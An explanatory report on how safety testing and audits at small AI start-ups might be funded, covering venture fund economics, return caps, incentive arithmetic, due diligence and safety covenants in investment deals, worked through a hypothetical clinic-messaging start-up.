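# Paying for safety and assurance work in early-stage AI companies: investor support, return caps and reinvested surplus

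## What safety work a young AI company needs and how venture money reaches it

Safety work in an AI company means finding out what harm its systems could do and reducing that harm. Assurance means checking, through tests, audits or certification, whether a system and the company behind it meet stated requirements, and reporting the result to others. A company of five to fifty people seldom employs anyone specifically for this work. Most of its money comes from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously.

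Investors could close some of that gap by paying for the work, sending in people who know how to do it, or refusing to invest unless the company agrees to it. A more radical option is to limit what investors may earn and spend the money above the limit on something else, which could be safety work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried a version of this and gave it up. All of these approaches depend on the way venture finance ordinarily works, and many of their difficulties come from it.

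### The work itself

Suppose a company of twelve people sells clinics a program that reads patients' messages and drafts replies, using a large language model rented from a bigger developer. Before the program handles real messages, someone should write a risk assessment, which lists the ways it could hurt people. For example, it might rank a message describing a heart attack as routine, or put one patient's details into a letter to another. Without this list, the company doesn't know what to test. A founder and an experienced nurse could probably write a decent first version in a few days.

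Testing before release is a bigger job. Someone collects a few hundred old messages, asks doctors to mark the right response to each, adds some that are badly spelled or deliberately misleading, and counts the program's mistakes. The team should set the acceptable error rate before it sees the results, since a team that sets it afterwards is likely to choose one the product meets. The team also has to repeat the tests whenever the developer of the rented model updates it, because the old results no longer describe the product patients are using.

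Security overlaps with testing. The company has to control who can read the patient records and check whether text hidden in a message can make the program do things its makers never intended. Incident handling means preparing for the failures that still get through, so that a clinic knows whom to call and the person who answers has the authority to switch the program off. The company also has to document which model version it used, how it tested that version and what weaknesses it already knows about. An outside auditor can do very little without those records. The audit itself tends to come last because it costs cash, while the rest costs mostly staff time. It is the only item here that gives a customer or an investor more than the company's own word.

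Legal writing tends to describe safety work in more general terms. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article on how AI companies divide control and profit, Gad Weiss lists the usual internal measures as risk management policies, ethical guidelines, codes of conduct, training programs and safety committees. In a company of twelve, a safety committee would add little, because its members already talk regularly. The clinic company would get more from one named person with hours set aside for safety and the power to delay a release. A fifty-person company that trains its own models needs much more, including tests for dangerous abilities and protection against model theft.

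Some start-ups sell this work, or tools for it, to other companies. In *Accelerating Safely*, the investor Geoff Ralston asks for founders who will build products for information security, making advanced models easier to interpret, and early warning of new pathogens. Investors are already active in parts of this market. More than one in three cybersecurity seed deals (a company's earliest rounds of outside funding) went to AI security companies, even though the total number of these deals fell for a second straight quarter (Zorz, 2026).

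Investing in a company that sells safety tools is different from getting safety work done inside a company that makes something else. An investor can fund a firm that sells testing software while a company making AI for clinics never buys a licence or employs anyone who could use one. The seller also needs safety work of its own, since a firm that tests other people's models often has privileged access to them. Any total for "investment in AI safety" should count the two kinds of spending separately.

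### From a pension fund to a start-up

A venture fund is usually a partnership. The limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds, foundations and wealthy families, supply nearly all the money. The general partner (GP) is the firm that runs the fund and chooses its investments. LPs don't help run the fund or approve individual deals, so a foundation that wants to attach safety conditions to its money has to get them into the fund's agreement before it signs.

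A fund usually lasts about ten years. The GP makes most new investments in the first four or five years and spends the rest supporting the companies and selling its stakes. Weiss cites industry figures for 2011 to 2023 showing that US start-ups took an average of roughly five to six years to go from their first venture money to an "exit" when another company bought them, and five to eight when they listed on a stock exchange. This delay matters for any plan to pay for safety out of investors' gains. The clinic company, for example, needs its tester before launch, but any gains would come years later.

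General partners (GPs) earn a yearly management fee and a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest. *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025) covers about 2,000 private funds that use the software company Carta for administration. The median venture fund charged a 2% fee during its investment period, and the median GP took 20% of the profits. In funds of between $25 million and $100 million, the GP typically committed 1.5% of the total.

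At those rates, a $50 million fund collects a fee of $1 million a year, which has to cover salaries, rent, travel and examining every company the fund considers. If the fund holds 25 companies, that comes to $40,000 per company per year for everything the GP does. That is too little to give each company a full-time safety engineer, though it might cover one shared between companies. If the fund's investments return $150 million, the profit is $100 million, ignoring fees and contract details, and the GP's share is $20 million, against $750,000 of its own money at risk. Harm to patients affects this calculation only if it lowers a company's sale price.

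In exchange for money, investors get shares and some control. They normally hold convertible preferred stock. If the company sells for a disappointing price, this stock entitles them to a fixed sum, typically their original investment, before the founders and employees receive anything. If it sells well, they convert to common stock and take their percentage of the whole price. According to Weiss, an investor who leads a major funding round usually gets a board seat, while smaller investors may get an observer seat or a right to information. Investors often hold vetoes over major decisions as well. Their strongest influence may come from the timing of the money, because funds pay in stages and a company with three months of cash left will listen carefully to whoever might fund the next stage. An investor could then insist on an audit, or just as easily on an early launch.

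### A few winners pay for everything

Most venture investments do badly, and one or two produce most of a fund's gains, a pattern investors call power-law returns. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, used records kept since 1985 by Horsley Bridge, a limited partner in hundreds of venture funds. About 6% of the investments, which received 4.5% of the money invested, produced about 60% of the returns. Investments that returned more than ten times their cost averaged returns of around 20 times cost in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. Great funds also lost money on individual companies more often than good funds.

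CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) describes a stylized portfolio in which an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times the investment, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. These returns add up to $217 million, although the article gives the total as $260 million. The top five companies return $122 million, or 56% of the $217 million.

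Sources disagree about what investors should conclude from such numbers. Dixon recommends pursuing very large wins and accepting the failures. The CFA Institute article recommends avoiding losses, because a 10% cut in failures raises returns far more than a 10% better chance of finding the giant winner. Its estimate that the cut in failures would raise returns by 10 to 12% after tax looks too high. Moving six of the sixty failures into the 1.8-times group adds $10.8 million before tax, or about 5%. But a 10% better chance at the 50-times company adds only about 2%, so cutting failures still raises returns more.

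The dispute matters for safety because some safety work prevents losses of this kind. A leak of patient records, for example, could put the clinic company out of business. But start-ups also fail because too few people want the product, and an audit can't fix that. A GP who follows Dixon has good reason to spend limited time on the two or three companies that might pay for the whole fund, so the safety problems of the other twenty-odd will get little attention.

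Venture money is also concentrated in AI, and in a few companies and venture firms. AI companies took 65.4% of the value of US venture deals in 2025, according to the National Venture Capital Association, NVCA (2026). In the first half of 2026 their share was about 86%, or $355.9 billion out of $412.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's news report *PitchBook* (2026). International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) puts the worldwide share lower, at almost two thirds. Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to the data firm PitchBook (2026), which is close to half of all US venture money for the half-year. Five venture firms raised 73.1% of that quarter's new commitments from limited partners (LPs). The totals are therefore very weak evidence of whether a twelve-person company can afford a tester.

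### Two things called a cap

Very young companies often raise money with a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", which the start-up accelerator Y Combinator created in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares when the company first sells stock at an agreed price. According to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, the only term to negotiate is usually the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investment converts into shares. In the current standard version, dividing the investment by the cap gives the fraction of the company sold.

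A $100,000 investment at a $10 million valuation cap buys about 1% of the company. The Safe AI Fund, Geoff Ralston's fund for safety start-ups, invests on these terms, as McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. The valuation cap does not limit the investor's return, so if the company later sells for $1 billion without having issued more shares, that 1% is worth $10 million, or 100 times the investment.

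If the next funding round prices the company below the valuation cap, the SAFE may convert into a larger share, as Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* warns founders. At a value of $5 million, the same $100,000 would buy about 2%. Later rounds dilute the investor's share, so the investor knows its exact percentage only until new money comes in, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out in *Why are post-money SAFEs worse than pre-money SAFEs for founders*. If three later rounds each sell a fifth of the company, 1% shrinks to 0.51%, and the billion-dollar sale pays $5.1 million, which is still 51 times the investment.

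A return cap limits how much the investor may receive, usually to a multiple of the sum invested. With a return cap of 10 times, the investor in the undiluted example collects $1 million. The other $9 million is the surplus, which would have gone to the investor without the cap and now goes to another purpose. The valuation cap in the same contract, which determines the investor's share of the company, can stay at $10 million.

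Outcomes like the one in the example are very rare. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, examined 1,808 early-stage investments made on AngelList and found that only 1% of the profitable ones had returned 22 times or more, counting gains on paper. A return cap of 100 times would almost never have applied. A $10 million valuation cap is far below what the most sought-after companies accept. Walker (2026), in *Top Seed Valuations Hit Record Highs in Q2 2026*, reported that the 95th-percentile seed valuation reached $200 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $72.2 million a year earlier. At that valuation, $100,000 buys 0.05% of the company, and an investor with so small a stake has little bargaining power over how the company tests its product.

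### Bad motives and bad judgment

Weiss distinguishes two reasons a company might release something harmful. In a conflict problem, the managers gain from a decision that does society more harm than good. In a competence problem, they mean well but misjudge the risk. Such misjudgment can also lead managers to overestimate a danger and hold back a product that would have done good.

The clinic company could have either problem. Perhaps nobody thought to test messages written in Spanish, and the program misses emergencies in them, which is a forgivable kind of incompetence. Or perhaps the founders know about the Spanish messages and launch anyway, because the next round of funding depends on having forty clinics signed up by March. Expertise and services help in the first case, because a visiting tester would have caught the gap. In the second case, a tester would only tell the founders what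 they already know. Return caps and control rights are meant for that case. Caps shrink the reward for a reckless launch, and control rights let a person or body with no financial stake stop it. Weiss calls such a person or body an alignment steward.

Both remedies have limits. Weiss divides expertise into technical skill, or understanding how the system behaves, and policy skill, or seeing what it could do to people. The difficulty with an AI that picks missile targets is all technical, because the consequences of failure are obvious, while an AI that builds music playlists may use simple software but raise the hard question of whether it narrows people's tastes and reinforces cultural bias. On technical matters the founders nearly always know more than an outsider, especially before there is a product to examine. A borrowed expert who attends a quarterly board meeting is therefore unlikely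 to catch much, but one who spends a month with the engineers and knows how clinics go wrong might.

Control rights have a different weakness, which Weiss shows with a numerical example. A steward who cares only about society's interest has full legal control of a start-up whose product is worth 5 to society as it stands and 15 with an added safety feature. The company is nearly out of cash, and its investor threatens to let it fail, which would leave it worth 0, unless it releases the product at once. The steward releases the product without the feature, and society loses the extra 10. If the product were worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the steward would close the company, and society would lose the 5.

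In a summary of the article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss argues that such changes to control and profit rights do the most damage at companies without the talent and star power of OpenAI or Anthropic, because a founder whom outsiders can replace may put in less effort and employees with capped shares may go elsewhere. For a company of twelve, borrowing experts is a cheaper first step, provided the founders want to know what those experts find.

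## Working out who has reason to pay for the safety work

A founder who wants a product tested has to pay the tester, and whether anyone else will help pay depends on who gains from the work. The company gains if testing wins customers, prevents expensive failures or lowers what it might owe in court. Its investors gain only through the value of their shares. Customers benefit from a product that fails less often, as do people who had no say in buying it, such as a clinic's patients.

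### One expense, divided by who gains

Suppose the clinic company could spend $150,000 on a tester for most of a year and an outside audit at the end. This would cut the chance of a serious failure over two years from 10% to 2%. The figures are illustrative, and patients' losses include only those that nobody compensates.

| Who bears the loss | Cost of a failure | Expected gain from the work |
|---|---|---|
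| Company | $1,000,000 | $80,000 |
| Clinics | $300,000 | $24,000 |
| Patients | $4,000,000 | $320,000 |

The gains add up to $424,000, so the work is well worth its $150,000 cost to society. But the company receives only $80,000 of them. Even if the audit report also wins it contracts worth $30,000 in profit (which isn't a gain to society if an equally careful rival loses the same contracts), the company ends up $40,000 worse off. An investor with 20% of the shares loses $8,000 if the company pays the bill, and $128,000 if the investor pays it.

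Courts could move some of the patients' losses onto the company, but a start-up with $1.5 million in the bank can't pay $4 million, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) value an AI investment as its expected return minus an uncertainty penalty that grows with the investor's dislike of risk. The expected return includes only money the investor receives, so the patients' $320,000 doesn't affect it unless a law, a contract or an angry customer turns that loss into a cost for the company.

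Suppose the tests also delay the launch by six weeks, and the delay lowers the company's chance of becoming worth $1 billion from 2% to 1.9%. That lowers the company's expected value by $1 million. The investor's fifth of that loss, ignoring dilution, is $200,000, or about nine times its $22,000 share of the company's gains from testing. Power-law returns widen the gap because nearly all the value of the investor's stake lies in an unlikely success, so anything that might slow the company down looks expensive. Society doesn't necessarily lose the $1 million, because if a rival wins the market, clinics still get a program of this kind.

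The same arithmetic can favour testing. If large clinic chains refuse to sign without an audit, an audit might raise the chance of the billion-dollar outcome to 2.1%, which would gain the investor $200,000. The investor also has more reason to pay for testing as the company grows. Once the company is worth $1 billion, a failure that took 5% off its value would cost $50 million. Cutting the chance of that failure by eight percentage points is worth $4 million, of which the investor's share is $800,000. A fund would willingly pay for a tester by then, but the first patients used the program years earlier, when it had been tested least.

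### What a market would pay for by itself

A lot therefore depends on whether customers will pay more for a product that fails less often. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) built a mathematical model of a market where they will. One provider sells access to a large language model, and at least two competing firms build it into their products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots, but the model would also fit the clinic company and its rivals.

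The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model. Each firm then decides whether to add its own safety training, and finally how much to sell.

Only the firms bear the losses when the model misbehaves, through damaged reputation or penalties. A firm's cost per unit is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training, and N is the amount of useful safety data. The exponent β describes how quickly more data reduces this extra cost. If β is 0.5, halving it takes four times the data. A firm's own data count in full, but the provider's count for less because they are less specific to the firm's task. About n^ρ of the firm's examples are worth as much as n of the provider's, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, it takes 10,000 general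 examples to match 100 real clinic messages.

The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though it loses nothing directly from an accident. A safer model saves each firm money, and the provider captures part of that saving by charging more for access. Suppose safety training would save ten firms $10,000 each and the provider can capture half of the saving. It would collect $50,000, so it won't spend $70,000 on the training, even though the firms would gain $100,000 in total. The firms would be better off splitting the cost of the training themselves. In Tsoy's model they don't, because each firm bargains alone, and only after the provider has invested.

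Competition pushes firms to do more safety work, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Each firm therefore invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give a safety level about 1.5 times the profit-maximising one. But competition also shrinks each firm's sales, which reduces what it gains from making each sale safer. With the same products and β, going from two firms to ten lowers the safety level each firm aims for by a third. If more firms keep entering, the provider eventually takes over the work, since one round of its training serves all of them, and total safety rises again.

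Tsoy then compares two policies a government could use: enforcing a minimum level of safety with audits, or raising b by fining firms for accidents. In the model, both can raise investment in safety and neither lowers it. Both also cut profits, and a standard that is too strict can make firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them. The subsidies should go to whoever does the extra safety work, which is the firms if they run their own safety training and the provider if they leave it all to the provider. Tsoy notes that weak regulation backfired in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had only one firm. The finding that audits don't lower investment in safety therefore depends on the model's assumptions about the market.

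It also depends on perfect enforcement, identical firms and particular formulas for costs. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that access to the language model doesn't let one firm drive out the others, although venture investors hope for roughly that outcome. His main measure of welfare adds industry profits to consumers' benefit from the product but doesn't subtract the harm accidents do to consumers, though an appendix considers a version that does. Tsoy's model is useful for thinking about errors that a clinic would notice and complain about, but much less useful for harm to patients that the clinic never learns about.

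### What founders say about investors

The firms in Tsoy's model also know how safe their product is, and they reliably earn back what they spend on safety. Real founders say they deal with people who can't tell a careful product from a careless one. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 people, seven of whom worked in healthcare, at 20 early-stage AI start-ups in the United States before the release of ChatGPT. They recruited participants through mailing lists, direct messages and personal contacts, asked about technology, funding and ethics, and sorted the answers by theme.

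Founders said that investors often lacked the knowledge to judge an AI system or had no interest in the details. When two founders presented the science behind their product, investors dismissed it as a school project or a "science project". One founder said that accuracy had to come out at 90% or above, whatever it measured. If necessary, the company could count an answer as correct when it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. Another founder had deliberately used more varied data so that the model would work for more people, and its accuracy then looked worse than that of competitors who had tested on uniform data. For this founder, careful testing brought the expense of a tester's salary and also made the company harder to sell, because it reported its accuracy honestly.

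The pressure also came from the way funds raise money. One founder recalled venture investors at a previous company who wanted publicity to raise the next round at a higher valuation and impress their limited partners, although the business needed slow growth. Six of the founders were wary of venture capital, and five had used crowdfunding, which leaves investors with little direct control. One looked for investors who would accept losing some revenue for shared values, and had turned down clients' requests on those grounds. Another admitted that being able to refuse money was a luxury.

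Many of the founders said they kept rigorous methods inside the company while telling outsiders a simpler story. Winecoff and Watkins relied on the founders' own accounts, and founders have obvious reasons to describe themselves as the careful ones. The researchers interviewed no investors, and they warn that their sample is too small to represent AI start-ups in general. Still, the accounts are specific about how the pressure works. One account is more hopeful for anyone selling audits, because the founder found that customers trusted approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator, more than they trusted statistics. But the cost of getting that approval helped persuade another founder to drop an AI product that she thought could save lives.

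More recent research covers far more people but has less on start-ups. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Start-ups had more trouble doing this work than large companies, because the struggle to survive left little room for it. The finding about start-ups rests on six studies, and the one described in most detail dates from 2021, so the finding may not apply to companies whose employees now use AI for much of their work.

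Deng and colleagues also collected the arguments that staff use, or would like to use, to get money for this work. Staff can make the work cheaper, appeal to long-term profit and reputation, point to customers who want it, or cite the law. Customer demand seems to be the most useful for a small company. In two recent studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Legal arguments work best in companies that already have lawyers and compliance staff, and the clinic company has neither. Practitioners in many of the studies said that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. Nearly all of this evidence is what people told interviewers, since only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments.

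Involving investors may also change how founders think. Brattström (2026), in *What founders break when they move fast*, describes research with Marina Vorholzer on founders facing morally ambiguous choices. Founders felt less responsible when they shared a decision with investors, partners or regulators, and more responsible when one person clearly had the final say. Investor deadlines could distort their judgement. The research isn't specific to AI, but it suggests that a founder whose investor pays for safety may start to regard it as the investor's job.

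### Whether profit can drive safety

Some investors think the gap between private and public gains is smaller than all this implies. In a survey of 56 venture capital professionals, reported in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, nearly three-quarters expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. Ralston makes the fullest version of the argument in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He argues that decades of safety work created the market for air travel by making people trust it, and that online business couldn't function without cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry. He expects AI to follow the same path, with safety companies earning returns for their investors and making everyone else's products easier to sell. Ralston has a financial interest in being right, because his fund has backed such companies, including one that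 proves where an AI computation took place and one that develops insurance standards for AI agents.

The cybersecurity comparison is the better of the two. A company that suffers a break-in loses money itself, so it buys protection, much as the firms in Tsoy's model do. Aviation is a less convincing example of profit motivating safety. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point to aviation's mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting, and argue that private incentives don't provide the same stability. Airlines benefit commercially from being trusted, but nobody in the industry may opt out of the rules.

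Ralston doubts that purely profit-driven solutions will deal with misaligned systems that threaten human existence, governments that use AI surveillance to entrench themselves, or a society that can no longer agree on what is real. He writes that these dangers need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. His argument therefore covers roughly the harms that customers would pay to prevent.

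Some founders and researchers want to go further and use start-ups to work on alignment itself, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They argue that far more money is available for investment than for donations, and that paying customers quickly show a company whether its work is useful. Investors hoping for a very large return can fund speculative experiments that a cautious grant-maker might refuse. Successful companies would also produce wealthy founders and employees who care about safety and can fund the next group. Most of these start-ups would fail, as most start-ups do, but supporters of this approach think the few successes would justify the rest.

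One objection is that founders will work on whatever attracts investors. They may choose methods that improve today's products but fail on more capable systems, or drift from alignment into making AI more powerful. Advocates reply that companies aren't alone in this, since charities please donors and public agencies please politicians, and that the quality of decisions depends on who judges them. They want to build a group of investors with longer horizons and better technical judgement. Some also want every company doing this work to register as a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. One proposal would give founders small stakes in each other's companies, so that a founder could afford to attempt something likely to fail.

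The reply's point about charities is fair, but it makes the plan depend on investors who are still scarce. A patient investor in a ten-year fund also needs patient limited partners. And if the most likely way for an alignment start-up to make money is to sell itself to a large AI developer, it has a reason to keep its discoveries secret until the sale, even though the public would gain most from seeing them published.

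### The trillions that institutions manage

Moreira Tomei and colleagues look to institutional investors for the missing money. They count about $5 trillion in hedge funds, $5 trillion in private equity, $11 trillion in state-owned investment funds and $12 trillion in US pension funds. They write that using 1% of this money to encourage responsible AI could mobilise about $330 billion. By comparison, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy allocated $46 million to AI safety in 2023.

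They concede that the two sums aren't comparable. The $46 million was money to spend, while the $330 billion is savings that their owners expect to get back with a profit. A pension fund that sells one company's shares and buys those of a more careful company hasn't paid for any testing. Some of the money is also counted twice, because pension funds invest in hedge funds and private equity.

A fairer test is to suppose that the owners accepted a return half a percentage point lower on the $330 billion, and that the difference went to safety work. That would provide $1.65 billion a year, about 36 times the Open Philanthropy figure. The idea could therefore still work on a much smaller scale if pension trustees agreed to earn less, but Moreira Tomei and colleagues give no evidence that they would. Very little of the money could reach young companies, since all venture investment in 2022 came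 to about $394 billion by their own figures.

Their precedent is investment that takes account of environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. They cite a forecast that such funds would reach $33.9 trillion by 2026, which shows that institutions can apply tests other than profit. They acknowledge that inconsistent measures allowed many companies to look good without changing much, and they propose standard disclosures about AI to avoid a repeat. But disclosure costs money. They cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs cuts a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%. That implies the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance, and a company that hasn't launched has no revenue. They recommend lighter requirements for small companies, but investors would then know least about the companies with the least testing.

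Institutional investors can also ask companies questions. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) describes a project in which an investor and AI researchers interviewed 28 companies, including leading global and Australian ones, about how they managed AI. About a third of those invited declined, some because they had done little with AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. Since even established companies can refuse to talk to an institutional investor, a pension fund three steps removed from a start-up is unlikely to learn much by asking.

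### Comparing the payers

| Payer | Reason to pay | Best suited to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company budget | Sales, fewer failures, lower liability | Tests and records that customers ask for | Cash and time are shortest before launch |
| Fund fees | Higher share values and future profits | An adviser or tester shared between companies | The fee already has to cover everything the fund manager does |
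| Limited partners | Returns and, for some, a public mission | Shared staff agreed when the fund starts | Lower returns for the people whose money it is |
| Grants | A public mission | Harm to outsiders and research for publication | The money may replace what a company would have spent anyway |
| Government | Public safety | Harm to outsiders and rules for a whole market | Taxpayers bear the cost, and strict rules can drive firms out |

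A general partner has little reason to pay for safety work out of its fee. In the clinic example, testing adds $22,000 to the value of the fund's stake. If the fund ends in profit, the partner's usual 20% share of that gain is $4,400. Limited partners could pay instead by agreeing to an extra charge. On a $50 million fund, a charge of 0.3% a year would raise $150,000, about enough for one tester shared between 25 companies. A foundation could treat the charge as part of its mission, while a pension fund would have to explain the cost to its members.

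Several payers can also split a bill that none of them would pay alone. The clinic company gains $110,000 from the $150,000 of work, so it should be willing to pay up to $110,000. The clinics gain $24,000 and might pay it through higher prices. That leaves $16,000 for someone acting on behalf of the patients. A foundation that covered the full $150,000 would pay more than nine times as much for the same safety work. To pay only $16,000, though, it would have to know how much the work is worth to the company, and a founder applying for a grant has a strong incentive to understate that.

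None of these sums helps much if testing delays the launch and the founders think they are in a race. A $16,000 grant, or even a $150,000 one, won't make up for losing $1 million in expected value. A condition in one investor's contract slows down only the company that signs it, so it would help more if large customers or a regulator demanded the same tests from the company and its rivals, making them all wait.

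## Examining a start-up and writing safety duties into the deal

An investor can learn a lot about a start-up in the weeks before investing, because founders who want the money have good reason to answer questions. This examination, called due diligence, usually covers the market, the accounts, the founders' histories and who owns the code. Adding a safety review needn't take long. For a company of twelve, two or three days with the product, its contracts and the people who tested it should be enough to find the obvious gaps. The investor can then decide what to ask the founders to promise.

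### What to examine, and in what order

An investor should first look at the product and its users, because the same mistake can be harmless in one setting and fatal in another. An investor considering the clinic company should watch someone put made-up messages through the program and trace how each draft reply would reach a patient. A nurse who reads every draft can catch mistakes, but a mistake will probably get through if the nurse has 200 drafts to approve in an hour. The investor should also phone a couple of clinics, since one of them may have started sending replies at night with nobody checking.

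The investor should next examine the models and data the product depends on. The clinic company rents its model, so the investor should read the contract with the developer to find out how much warning the company gets before the model changes. The contract should also make clear whether the developer may keep patients' messages. The investor should also check the old messages the company uses for testing, because the clinics may not have had permission to share them.

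Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, two networks of investors, released a due diligence tool in December 2025 with the Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people's control over their data. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes the tool's first version, whose questions vary by company sector and stage so that a fund can add them to its existing checks. The questions cover a company's strengths and blind spots, and how its choice of data, suppliers and design affects users' trust and the company's ability to keep operating. They also cover problems that build up unnoticed when a company relies on another firm's model and can't easily stop using it.

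The investor could ask the founders to list the harms they foresee, and ask a doctor who has never seen the product to make a separate list. If the doctor thinks of emergencies described in Spanish and the founders don't, the company probably has a competence problem, and a good tester would help. If the founders had thought of these emergencies and planned to launch anyway, the investor should worry more about their motives and ask for stronger terms.

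An investor should look beyond the accuracy figure when reviewing a start-up's existing tests. One founder interviewed by Winecoff and Watkins explained how a company could reach 90% accuracy by changing what counted as a correct answer. The investor should therefore ask for the raw results, including the failures, and the date the team set its pass mark. It should also bring twenty messages of its own and watch what the program does with them.

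The investor also needs to know who is responsible for safety, and a name on an organization chart isn't enough to show that. The investor can ask that person in private when they last delayed a release, and should also ask who would switch the program off at two o'clock on a Sunday morning.

The last step is to decide which problems the company must fix before the deal closes.

| Finding at the clinic company | When to fix it | Term in the deal |
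|---|---|---|
| Clinics had no permission to share the test messages | Before closing | No payment until the company deletes or replaces them |
| The model's developer can change it without warning | Before closing, if the developer will agree | A new supplier contract with a notice period |
| Nobody has tested emergencies in Spanish | After closing, before launch | A testing covenant |
| Nobody is on call at night | Within 30 days of closing | A named person and a deadline |
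| No outsider has audited the company | Within a year of closing | A budget for the audit |

Before the deal closes, the investor should look for any problem that would make it walk away, since it can still do so easily. Work that needs the investor's money has to wait until after closing. The company can't hire a tester with money it hasn't received, so a demand for complete testing before closing would favour start-ups that are already rich.

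### What investors do now

Only 14% of the 56 venture investors in the earlier survey, or about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha. Just 27% thought their firm had enough expertise, although 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general. Yet 73% of the investors, and 83% of those with more than five years' experience, expected responsible AI to pay off financially. Reframe ran the survey between September 2025 and February 2026, and Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, reports that the research team also interviewed 30 investors and limited partners.

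The figures for venture capital as a whole may well be worse, because Reframe and ImpactVC sent the survey to their own communities, whose members already have an interest in responsible investing. Reframe also offers training and the due diligence tool, so it benefits if investors feel unprepared. But the respondents had little reason to understate their competence, which makes the 14% more believable than the 73%.

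Some pressure comes from limited partners. About half the respondents expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. Limited partners in the United States have begun asking directly about AI risk. European investors also reported strong pressure, but no notable recent increase. Investors were understandably more frustrated by uncertainty about future rules than by the cost of complying with them, since a fund can budget for a known cost.

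A 2023 study by Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre looked at ten large venture funds and two start-up accelerators that backed generative AI. Only one of the twelve said it checked for human rights issues when deciding whether to invest. The study covered human rights policies, while the 2026 survey covered investors' opinions of their own work, so comparing them can't show whether practice has improved.

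Also in 2023, the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments for start-ups and their investors, which more than thirty venture firms signed. The commitments cover support from the company's leaders, openness, forecasting of risks and benefits, testing, and continuing improvement. These topics are reasonable, but a founder can agree to all of the commitments without running any tests.

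*Responsible AI Assessment & Benchmark for Venture Capital and AI Companies*, from Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, lets a company assess itself and gives it recommendations suited to its stage. The company decides who sees its results, and the centre uses only combined data to show how companies compare. That privacy should encourage honest answers. Founders may answer less honestly if an investor makes them hand over the results, so the investor might do better to ask what the company changed after reading them. Reframe's tool suits an investor better because the investor asks the questions and can follow up on a weak answer.

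### The terms an investor can ask for

A covenant is a promise in an investment contract to do, or not do, a stated thing. The simplest safety covenant sets a minimum budget. The clinic company, for example, might promise to spend at least $150,000 on testing and an outside audit in its first year. The investor can check the spending in the accounts, and the covenant protects the tester's salary when cash runs short. A founder could still meet the minimum by calling a salesperson a "trust lead" and counting their salary, so the contract should count only payments to outside testers and the wages of people who spend most of their week on testing. Even then, the covenant doesn't guarantee the quality of the work.

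Paying in stages gives an investor more influence. The investor might pay $1.2 million at closing and $800,000 when it receives the tester's full report on the product's safety. It should make the second payment whatever the result, but make the product's launch depend on passing. If the payment itself depended on passing, the founders would want an easy test, and a company that failed would lose the cash it needed to fix the fault.

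Information rights usually entitle an investor to accounts and other business reports. They can also cover test results, warnings of a change of model, and notice of any serious incident within two days. Founders should find these terms easy to accept because they cost almost nothing. Information rights don't stop a dangerous release, but an investor can't enforce a promise about testing without seeing the test results.

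A board seat lets the investor raise safety concerns before the company makes a decision, but it is less certain that the investor will do so. Weiss writes that venture investors almost never sue founders, because they would lose future deals if they became known for being hard on founders. He cites anecdotal evidence that they hesitate to criticise founders even in board meetings. Safety terms should therefore take effect without anyone having to start an argument, for example by having the tester send results straight to the board.

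Investors' vetoes commonly cover decisions such as paying dividends or buying back shares, and they could also cover releasing an untested product to patients. A release veto would need special drafting, since 85% of the start-up charters filed in 2022 followed the NVCA's model, according to research that Weiss cites. It could also tempt the investor to refuse a safe release until the founders accepted worse terms in the next funding round. To prevent this, the contract can end the veto automatically when the product passes its test.

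The contract also has to state what happens when the company breaks a promise. The better remedies are stopping the release, withholding the next payment or sending in a tester at the company's expense. Ordinary damages work badly because a court would normally compensate the investor only for its own loss, with money from a company it partly owns. In the earlier example, a serious failure cost patients $4 million and the company $1 million, so an investor with 20% of the shares lost $200,000. Demanding the investment back won't help much either if the company has spent it.

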